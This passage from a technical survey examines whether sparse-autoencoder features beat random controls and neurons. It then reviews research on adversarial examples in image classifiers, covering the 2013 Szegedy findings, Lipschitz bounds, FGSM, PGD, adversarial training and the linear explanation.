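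The dictionary also depends on choices unrelated to the network under study. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features depending on their random starting weights. Leask and colleagues found that latents in a dictionary of one size break down into latents from a dictionary of another size. Shi and colleagues note that some studies recover stable subspaces even where the individual directions are unstable, so part of the problem may be that the objective does not single out one set of axes.

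The dictionary also leaves out part of $h$. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, Anthropic's researchers reported dictionaries that explained at least 65% of the variance in a middle layer, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the unexplained share in one layer of Gemma 2 9B as dictionaries grew. The curve levels off at 18.6%, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes they measured and might not hold.

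A small remainder may still matter, because variance is a poor guide to importance. Gurnee and colleagues, in a report that Shi and colleagues summarise, split a model's vectors for various concepts into two components. The smaller component held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the matching component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the larger component. Gurnee and colleagues self-published the report, which covers proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

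### Autoencoders with random parts

Researchers cannot compare an autoencoder's dictionary of directions with the network's true features, so they usually judge it by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder could score if its directions could not be learned freely in training. Szegedy and colleagues had asked much the same question in 2013 about units, which autoencoders were supposed to improve on.

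The first of three controls froze the decoder at random values, so the dictionary consisted of random directions. The second let each dictionary column move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The third froze the encoder's weights, so random projections determined which inputs activated each latent. In each control, the other parameters trained as usual.

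In one test, automated interpretability, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each latent from up to 15 text passages that strongly activated it. Given 100 passages, half of which activated the latent, a second copy of the model used the description to predict which ones did. Average accuracy over 200 latents was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with the decoder held near its starting point. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

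To test concept detection, Korznikov and colleagues picked the latents whose values differed most between examples with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trained a simple classifier on them. Guessing would score 0.5. To test causal editing, they transferred some latent values from one input to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The results below are averages over three training runs for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

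| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Detection, one latent | Detection, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the controls as matching full training. In their abstract, the controls score 0.69 for detection and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for full training on both, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the decoder kept near its starting values. Neither control does that well on both tests. Across all their models and layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing.

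The control near the random start also allows more learning than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a chance of less than $10^{-315}$ of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction, but a column can move a long way towards a feature without reaching it. It can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, a random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 with that feature. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31. Under that limit, detection fell only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

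The autoencoder with a frozen decoder is the cleaner comparison with random directions, although its encoder still learns. It came close to the fully trained one on detection but fell well short on editing. This suggests that finding one latent that tracks a concept is weak evidence of the dictionary's quality, perhaps because, among 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

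Trained dictionaries do beat controls on other tests. Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents to try to control how GPT-2 small picks out the right name in a sentence, and a decoder frozen at random values did markedly worse than trained ones. Karvonen and colleagues used networks trained on transcripts of chess games, where the board position is known exactly. Their best dictionaries scored 0.48 for how well single latents identified facts about the board, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a network with random weights, so they had found something the network had learned. They also missed much of it, since linear detectors trained with the correct answers scored 0.98.

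### Evidence for dictionary features and for neurons

Dictionary features also tend to do better than single neurons in direct comparisons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on factual recall in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using the ParaRel collection of facts. Deleting the selected features lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of deleting selected neurons. When a language model predicted the features' activity from descriptions, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual activity, four times the correlation for neurons.

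Part of this advantage may come from where in the network the features were found. Those with the largest effect came from the running sum to which each layer adds its output, while the neurons were inside the layers. Features from inside the layers had a slightly smaller effect, though still well above that of neurons. Deleting a feature also replaces the activation vector with an imperfect reconstruction, which could change the answer. Trained features outperformed the random directions that Chen and colleagues included among their baselines, but plain random directions are a weaker baseline than an autoencoder with a frozen decoder.

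Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for images in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They generated pictures that activated 100 features and 100 neurons of the vision model DINOv3, and GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures shared a concept. The features averaged 2.90 and the neurons 2.24, and 74% of features passed a threshold of 2.5, compared with 28% of neurons. This was a small pilot with one AI rater, but it supports preferring features to neurons in that model. It does not answer Korznikov and colleagues, because it did not test random directions.

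Individual neurons can be meaningful too, at least when a network has many of them. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units on artificial data with 60 input coordinates. The data fell into 25 clusters, and the number to be predicted depended on a different coordinate in each. They called a unit specialised if its incoming weights pointed almost entirely along the directions relevant to one cluster. They then checked whether that cluster accounted for more than half of the unit's squared activation, with all clusters weighted equally.

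With ReLU, 16% of the units that mattered to the output were specialised, and 66% of these passed the activity test, or about 10% of the units that mattered. With ReGLU, a newer nonlinearity in which one weighted sum controls another, the shares were 44% and 96%, or about 42% overall. Randomly reoriented weights produced essentially no specialised units. These units are in the network's last hidden layer, so the result counts against a general claim that units in that layer have no special meaning. But the layer has 4,096 units, far more than 25 clusters require, so the network had little need for superposition, whereas a language model may have to represent many more features than it has units.

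A third approach starts from neurons and splits them up. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weights into components without running any text through the model. ROTATE compares a weight vector with the directions for all the words and word pieces the model can output, then looks for nearby directions that affect a few of these strongly and most of them hardly at all. After finding one, it masks the words involved and searches again, for 50 searches in all.

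The researchers tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. To check a component, they had a language model write examples that fit its description, then measured whether these activated the neuron more than neutral examples did. Between 46% and 71% of components passed, compared with 33% to 49% for features from existing sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. ROTATE also found the same components from different random starting points, which is an advantage over autoencoders. However, the autoencoders in this comparison were built to reconstruct activations, not to break neurons into components. ROTATE also assumes that meaningful components line up with the model's vocabulary, so it could miss a concept that a small set of words can't express.

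### Defining a concept before proving something about it

Suppose someone wants to prove that a certain later computation follows whenever a language model represents a word as beginning with S. If they define this condition as "latent 4,127 is active", the theorem may leave out "short" because of absorption. A verifier would not detect the omission, because the statement about the latent could still be true. Retraining the autoencoder could also change what the latent means, and therefore what the theorem implies about words, even though the language model had not changed. A more repeatable method such as ROTATE would reduce this second problem, but a repeatable method can still return the same wrong direction every time.

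A feature's definition has to come from outside the method used to recover it. The spelling of a word, the position of a chess piece and the cluster that produced an artificial data point all have such definitions. An analyst can then take a latent or a direction as a candidate and measure, or perhaps prove, how often it disagrees with the definition over a stated set of inputs. A cat has no exact definition, so the analyst can only measure agreement with human labels on a given set of photographs. Shi and colleagues distinguish between being able to read a feature's value from a layer, finding its actual direction, and showing that the network uses it. A theorem about what the network does with a concept has to establish that the network uses it, and a good detection score is not enough to show this.

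## Adversarial examples as Szegedy and colleagues found them

The second half of the 2013 paper turns from hidden units to the whole network, treated as a function from images to classes. Szegedy and colleagues asked how far one has to move from a correctly classified image to reach one that the network puts in another class. Verifying local robustness involves much the same question, but a proof has to rule out every nearby error, whereas an attack has to find only one.

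### Searching for the smallest change

Let $x$ be an image with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $f(x)$ its predicted class, and $l$ some other class. The problem is to

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \qquad x + r \in [0, 1]^n.$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the class causes the difficulty, because $f$ stays constant until the class changes and so gives no hint about which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved a smoother problem:

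$$\text{minimise } c\,\|r\|_2 + \mathrm{loss}(x + r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0, 1]^n.$$

The loss is the one used in training, with $l$ in place of the correct label, and it falls as the network gives $l$ a higher probability. Training computes how the loss depends on each weight, and the same calculation can show how it depends on each pixel. A standard optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS uses this information to change the image so that the loss falls, while keeping every pixel within its allowed range.

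The constant $c$ sets how heavily the search penalises distortion. If $c$ is very large, the search leaves the image almost unchanged and the class stays the same. If $c$ is very small, the search may change the image far more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues repeated the search for different values of $c$, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the aim as finding the value that gives the closest adversarial example.

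Szegedy and colleagues say that this method would find the true minimum if the loss were a convex, bowl-shaped function of the pixels. A network's loss generally has many local minima, and L-BFGS may stop at one that is not the lowest. The loss is also only a stand-in for the condition that the network classifies the image as $l$.

A successful search proves that an error exists at the distance found, but there may be a closer one. If the search fails, errors may still exist. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used formal verification to construct adversarial examples and prove that no closer ones existed.

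### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as $\|r\|_2 / \sqrt{n}$, the root-mean-square change per pixel, to compare images of different sizes. They report finding a close adversarial example for every image they tried on several MNIST networks, AlexNet and a network trained on 10 million images from YouTube.

The average distortion for 64 AlexNet examples was 0.0065, or less than 2 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit brightness scale. In the examples Szegedy and colleagues printed, AlexNet classified every altered photograph as an ostrich. The changes to MNIST digits were about ten times larger. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) points out that people can easily see the changes that fool linear classifiers on MNIST, so "imperceptible" describes the photographs better than the digits.

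Later replications found somewhat larger distortions. In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) ran the L-BFGS attack on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units and measured an average distortion of 0.089 over 900 examples, compared with 0.065 in 2013 for a network of the same size. For VGG16, an ImageNet network from 2014, the average over 112 examples was 0.0107. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) repeated much of the 2013 table for MNIST and found distortions 1.3 to 2 times the originals. They also tested convolutional networks, which are not in the 2013 table, and found distortions of 0.09 to 0.12. Differences of this size are not surprising, because the result of an approximate search depends on details such as the optimiser's settings and the choice of target class.

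### Whether the same images fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues then tested the adversarial images made for each MNIST model on the others. Three of the models were linear classifiers, trained with increasingly strong penalties on large weights. Two had two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one model and 200 in the other. The sixth used a hidden layer of 400 units taken from an autoencoder. The last three columns of the table below give the share of images that each network with hidden layers misclassified.

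| Model the images were made for | Its normal test error | Average distortion | 100-100 network | 200-200 network | Autoencoder network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, penalty 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, penalty 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, penalty 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-100 network | 1.64% | 0.058 | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-200 network | 1.54% | 0.065 | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
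| Autoencoder network | 1.9% | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| None: random noise | – | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| None: random noise | – | 0.3 | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

These images came from the training set, on which the three networks normally made almost no errors. Transfer between the 100-100 and 200-200 networks was modest, at 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. The highest rates came from the two linear models with the strongest penalties, but their images also had the largest distortions. The size of the distortions alone doesn't explain the errors, because random noise of size 0.1 caused almost none.

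For a stricter test, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second. They tested the minimal adversarial examples, then enlarged each perturbation to a distortion of 0.1 without changing its direction and tested again. Each cell below gives the error rates before and after enlargement.

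| Images made for | Network A (first half) | Network B (first half) | Network C (second half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, 100-100 | 100% → 100% | 26.2% → 98% | 5.9% → 43% |
| Network B, 123-456 | 6.25% → 96% | 100% → 100% | 5.1% → 22% |
| Network C, 100-100 | 8.2% → 27% | 8.2% → 50% | 100% → 100% |
| None: random noise | 2.2% → 2.6% | 2.6% → 2.8% | 2.4% → 2.7% |

Before enlargement, transfer between the halves was weak. The images caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2%, while the networks normally misclassified about 2% of test images. One would expect this of minimal examples, because they lie just across the first network's boundary. A second network will still classify them correctly if its boundary is slightly further away.

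Enlarging the perturbations raised the error rates between halves to 22–50%, while noise of the same size still caused error rates below 3%. This is good evidence that separately trained networks share some of the same weak directions, and that adversarial examples do not come only from overfitting to a particular training set. However, all three networks were small and learned from the same kind of images.

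Szegedy and colleagues also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. A 100-100 network trained this way reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for ordinary training with a weight penalty. Shalizi doubted this removed the problem and suggested it might only move the adversarial examples elsewhere. Test error can't show whether that happened, because it doesn't measure how close the remaining errors are to correctly classified inputs.

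### A bound on how fast the scores can change

An attack can show only that a network is unstable. To look for a guarantee of stability, Szegedy and colleagues turned to the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function can stretch distances. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|g(x + r) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|r\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } r.$$

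For a chain of layers, the constants multiply. If the first layer stretches a difference by at most $L_1$ and the second stretches what it receives by at most $L_2$, then

$$\|g_2(g_1(x + r)) - g_2(g_1(x))\|_2 \le L_2\,\|g_1(x + r) - g_1(x)\|_2 \le L_2 L_1\,\|r\|_2.$$

ReLU never moves two values further apart, so the Lipschitz constant of a layer $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)$ is at most the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector, which is its largest singular value, or spectral norm. The product of the layers' spectral norms remains the basic upper bound on the whole network's constant in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

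Szegedy and colleagues list bounds for AlexNet's eight layers but do not multiply them. Leaving aside the normalisation layers, which they treat separately, the product is

$$2.75 \times 10 \times 7 \times 7.5 \times 11 \times 3.12 \times 4 \times 4 \approx 790{,}000.$$

Suppose the correct class leads every other class by 10 points in the scores, and the pixels enter the network on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|r\|_2$, which happens if both scores move by the same amount in opposite directions. No perturbation can therefore change the class if

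$$\|r\|_2 < \frac{10}{\sqrt{2} \times 790{,}000} \approx 0.000009.$$

Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single 8-bit step gives a perturbation of $1/255 \approx 0.004$, over 400 times the largest the guarantee covers. The guarantee therefore applies to no 8-bit image except the original.

The attack also gives a lower bound on $L$. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a distortion of 0.0065 is a Euclidean distance of about 2.5. If a perturbation that small overcomes a lead of 10, $L$ must be at least $10/(\sqrt{2} \times 2.5) \approx 2.8$. The true constant could lie anywhere between 2.8 and 790,000. An upper bound below 2.8 would have ruled out such perturbations, but a bound of 790,000 does not show that they exist, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged.

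The product can be far larger than the true constant because each layer may stretch a different direction. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two positive numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers return the original numbers, so the true constant is 1.

Measurements suggest that the gap is large in trained networks too. For one MNIST network in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), the simple upper bound was 2,042 and a tighter one was 801, but the steepest change between any two test images compared was 18.9 per unit of distance. The true constant may be higher than 18.9, because comparing two images can miss a short, steep stretch between them.

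Computing the constant exactly is impractical in general. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm solves every case efficiently unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Shalizi objected instead that the constant covers all inputs, while an adversarial example concerns the neighbourhood of one image. A bound for that neighbourhood alone can be much smaller, as *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) reports for AlexNet and other networks.

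### Steep, not discontinuous

The functions that networks learn are continuous in the mathematical sense, although Szegedy and colleagues call them "fairly discontinuous" in their abstract. Their own analysis shows that these functions have a finite Lipschitz constant, which makes them continuous because shrinking the change to the input shrinks the change to the output. The scores can still be steep in some directions.

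The predicted class jumps at a boundary, as it does for any classifier that assigns more than one class on a connected set of inputs. Shalizi described the finding more accurately when he said that the classifier is not "perceptually continuous", meaning that it can assign different classes to two images that look the same to people.

### How accurate networks can have errors nearly everywhere

The 200-200 network misclassified only 1.54% of test images, yet the attack found an error close to every image it was given. These facts are compatible because they concern two different quantities. For a random image $x$ with correct label $y$, they are

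$$\text{average-case error} = P\big[f(x) \ne y\big],$$

$$\text{worst-case error} = P\big[f(x + r) \ne y \text{ for some } r \text{ with } \|r\| \le \varepsilon\big].$$

A test set gives an estimate of average-case error. For worst-case error, an image counts as a failure if any point within ε of it is misclassified.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a square of side 1, and a classifier is wrong only in vertical stripes 0.0001 wide, spaced 0.1 apart. The stripes cover 0.1% of the square, so the classifier is 99.9% accurate. But every point is within 0.05 of a stripe, so the classifier's worst-case error at ε = 0.05 is 100%.

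In high dimensions, errors can be close to most inputs without any such pattern. At Shalizi's reading group, David Choi suggested that this might be a general effect, since most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its surface. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) gives proofs for several kinds of data. For example, suppose each input has 784 independent coordinates, all normally distributed with standard deviation 1. If a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, whichever inputs those are, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, while two random inputs are typically about 40 apart. This shows that a classifier can have a low average error and still have errors close to many inputs. Images do not follow this distribution, so the calculation does not show that this must be true of image classifiers.

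Ordinary test errors and adversarial errors also tend to occur in different places. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial image problem with a known true boundary between the classes. When training approximated an unlimited supply of data, test errors clustered near that boundary, on images that people also found harder. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. They fell by 90% when Kindermans and Staats allowed only adversarial images from the same family as the data. A test set drawn from that family, however large, would not contain most of the errors an attacker can reach.

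### Why random noise usually misses the errors

Adding random noise to test images is a poor way to find these errors. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which left them barely readable, and 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with a distortion of about 0.06, roughly one-sixteenth the size of the noise, left none classified correctly.

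If each of an image's 784 pixels receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the whole perturbation has a length of about 28σ, but it moves the image only about σ along any one direction chosen in advance. An adversarial distortion of 0.06 moves the image about 1.7, all in a direction that reaches the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.1 would typically move it only about 0.1 in that direction.

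Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turned this observation into a bound. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε from the image, and we draw random points evenly from a ball of radius δ around the image, where δ is at least ε. The probability that a point falls on the wrong side is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

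For $n = 784$ and a ball twice as wide as the distance to the boundary, this is below $10^{-49}$.

They also tried the experiment on real networks. An attack on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, succeeded for 94.2% of ImageNet images. For each of these images, the researchers drew 2,000 random perturbations of up to ten times the length of the successful attack. These random perturbations caused misclassification for only 2.5% of the images.

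Random noise caused errors more often on CIFAR-10, where Sutton and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of classes. At ten times the length of the attack, noise caused an error for about 41% of the vulnerable test images, whereas the flat-boundary bound predicts errors for at most 1 image in 5,000 after 2,000 draws. The difference may arise because real boundaries curve towards the image, or because the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error. If the true distance were half as large, the bound would rise to about 1% per draw, and 2,000 draws could easily include an error.

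Random testing therefore has some use, particularly with strong noise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that models misclassify some noisy versions of most CIFAR test images, even when trained on noisy images. But a network that passes thousands of random trials may still misclassify a point much closer to the original image than any of those tried.

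### The comparison with the rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples form a set with extremely low probability, so a test set almost never contains one, but that the set is dense, like the rational numbers. Every stretch of the number line contains rationals, yet a number drawn at random from a continuous range has probability 0 of being rational.

Tanay and Griffin built a classifier that fits this description. It labels irrational numbers correctly as positive or negative and gives every rational number the wrong label. It is right with probability 1 on a random real number, but every real number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it.

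A neural network with continuous scores cannot have errors that are spread like the rational numbers. If the correct class leads by any amount, the Lipschitz bound guarantees a region around the image with no errors. The radius of 0.000009 for AlexNet was useless in practice, but it is enough to show that the errors are not literally dense. An error in which the wrong class has a clear lead is also surrounded by a small region of errors, so it is not a single point as a rational number is.

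The conjecture makes more sense if it means that small pockets of error may lie within a short, but not arbitrarily short, distance of almost every image. Even then, as Tanay and Griffin point out, it doesn't explain why training should produce such pockets. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the networks' strong nonlinearity caused them. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a nearly opposite explanation, based on linearity, in which the errors occupy broad regions instead of small pockets.

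## Why adversarial examples exist: the linear explanation and its rivals

Goodfellow and colleagues started from classifiers with no hidden layers at all. These have adversarial examples too, so strong nonlinearity cannot be necessary.

### Many small changes to one sum

Suppose a classifier computes a linear score $w \cdot x + b$. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \eta = \sum_i w_i \eta_i$. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed ε in size, each term is largest when $\eta_i$ has size ε and the same sign as $w_i$. The best perturbation is therefore $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and

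$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose a two-class logistic classifier has weights of size 0.05, and we change each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by ε = 0.25, choosing the signs so that every change shifts the logit in the same direction. Each pixel contributes only 0.0125, but the total shift is 9.8, which would be enough to take the classifier from 99.3% confidence in one class to 99.3% confidence in the other. If we chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel, leaving a typical shift of $0.0125 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.35$.

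The max norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels the image has, but the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to accidentally performing steganography, which means hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if other patterns in the image are much stronger.

### The fast gradient sign method

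A deep network is not a weighted sum of pixels, but close to a given image its training loss $J$ is approximately one:

$$J(x + \eta) \approx J(x) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$, which lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel, now plays the part of $w$. The same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

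This takes one gradient calculation, whereas the L-BFGS attack of 2013 needs a long search. Goodfellow and colleagues expected one calculation to be enough because ReLU and similar units behave nearly linearly. Designers choose these units for that behaviour, which makes networks easier to train.

They tried it on several models, including maxout networks, whose units return the largest of several weighted sums, and radial basis function (RBF) networks. RBF networks are much less linear, since each unit responds only to inputs near a particular point.

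| Model and data | ε | Error rate on altered images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. An ε of 0.25 is far larger than the smallest difference between pixel values, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

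These results show that the gradient at an image is a good guide to where errors lie, but they are weaker evidence that linearity causes the errors. The RBF network was wrong less often and had almost no confidence in its mistakes, which fits the linear explanation, but it differs from the other models in other ways besides being less linear.

### Broad regions of error

Goodfellow and colleagues also shifted a handwritten 4 by varying amounts ε, positive and negative, along its FGSM direction and recorded the ten class scores. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the image stayed misclassified over a wide range of ε. The test covered only one image and one direction, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if errors were scattered among correct classifications like rational numbers among the reals.

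Broad regions also help to explain why adversarial examples fool other networks. A perturbation made for one model fools a second if it is large enough and points roughly along the second model's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the models choose the same wrong class because they all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. To test this, they gave a softmax classifier and an RBF network the adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%.

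The difference is in the direction the linear explanation predicts, but the RBF network also chose the same wrong class as the softmax classifier for 53.6% of the examples that both misclassified. The RBF network may therefore be partly linear, or some wrong classes may be natural mistakes for any model. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not account for every shared error.

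They had more success ruling out the idea that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks. In that case, averaging several networks should help, but an average of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of examples designed against the whole group and 87.9% of those designed against only one member.

### Adversarial training and the defences that failed

If the worst perturbation is cheap to compute, one can train on it. For logistic regression with labels $y = \pm 1$, we can even write the worst case exactly, so that training minimises the average of

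$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \;-\; y(w \cdot x + b)}\big).$$

For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues used a method called adversarial training. They averaged the ordinary loss with the loss on FGSM examples, and recomputed those examples as the weights changed. The maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was 81.4%. The error rate on ordinary test digits also fell, from 0.94% to about 0.78%, when they used a larger network.

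Training on random noise of the same size did almost nothing to reduce errors on FGSM examples. The error rate was 86.2% after training with 0.25 added or subtracted at random, and 90.4% after training with uniform noise. Random noise usually doesn't cause errors, so it gives the network few difficult inputs to learn from.

The figure of 17.9% applies only to an attacker who takes a single step. A stronger attacker takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

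$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{(t)})\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues used PGD both to attack networks and to train them, and found that a network trained on single-step examples could still have almost no defence against it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, treat it as well established that PGD is the stronger attack.

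Many other defences failed because they made the gradient useless without removing the errors. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never affects the result, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack makes no progress. But the attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient, or use adversarial examples made for another network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this pattern in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and defeated a series of recently published defences with attacks adapted to each. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Training on PGD examples held up better, and Gorton and Lewis still call adversarial training the dominant defence.

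These repeated failures are the main practical argument for proving robustness instead of testing it against known attacks.

### What "linear" has to mean

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region where no unit switches between active and inactive. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, used this to test a strict form of the linear explanation, that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. Their algorithm follows a straight line through the network layer by layer and solves for every point where a unit's input crosses zero, which gives a complete list of the linear pieces along the line.

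The lines from images to their FGSM versions crossed many pieces. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random line, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the pieces did not have similar slopes, since the gradients along the FGSM lines differed from the gradient at the original image by over 250% on average. They concluded that the basic assumption of the linear explanation was false.

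A theorem appears to support the opposite conclusion. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, studied networks with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x),$$

where all the weights are random and normally distributed, the sign of $f$ gives the class, and σ can be ReLU or almost any other common nonlinearity. They scaled the input so that its length is $\sqrt{d}$, for $d$ input dimensions. The output and the length of its gradient then both stay at around 1 as $d$ grows. A step against the gradient that is only slightly longer than 1 should thus reverse the sign, though it is tiny compared with $\sqrt{d}$. Montanari and Wu proved that it does, with a probability that approaches 1 as $d$ and the number of hidden units grow. They did not need to show that the network is nearly linear everywhere around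 $x$, only that it is nearly linear along the gradient.

This distinction goes a long way towards reconciling the two results. If a score $s$ moves along a straight line from $x$ to $x + \eta$, its total change is

$$s(x + \eta) - s(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla s(x + t\eta) \cdot \eta \; dt.$$

Linearity along the attack depends only on the gradient's component along $\eta$. For example, suppose the gradient is (1, 0) at the image and (1, 3) further along. The gradient has changed by 300%, but the slope along the first coordinate is still 1 throughout. The figure of 250% therefore rules out strict linearity, but the network could still be nearly linear along the attack.

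The linear explanation has content only if the slope at the original image predicts how far the score will move. A steep average slope along the attack is not enough, because any perturbation that changes the class over a short distance has one by definition. FGSM's high success rates suggest that the slope at the original image often predicts the movement well enough for an attack, but they do not measure how accurate the prediction is.

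The theorem also concerns untrained networks. Montanari and Wu mention a related proof for trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but it allows at most $\sqrt{d}$ training examples. For MNIST, that would be 28 images instead of 60,000.

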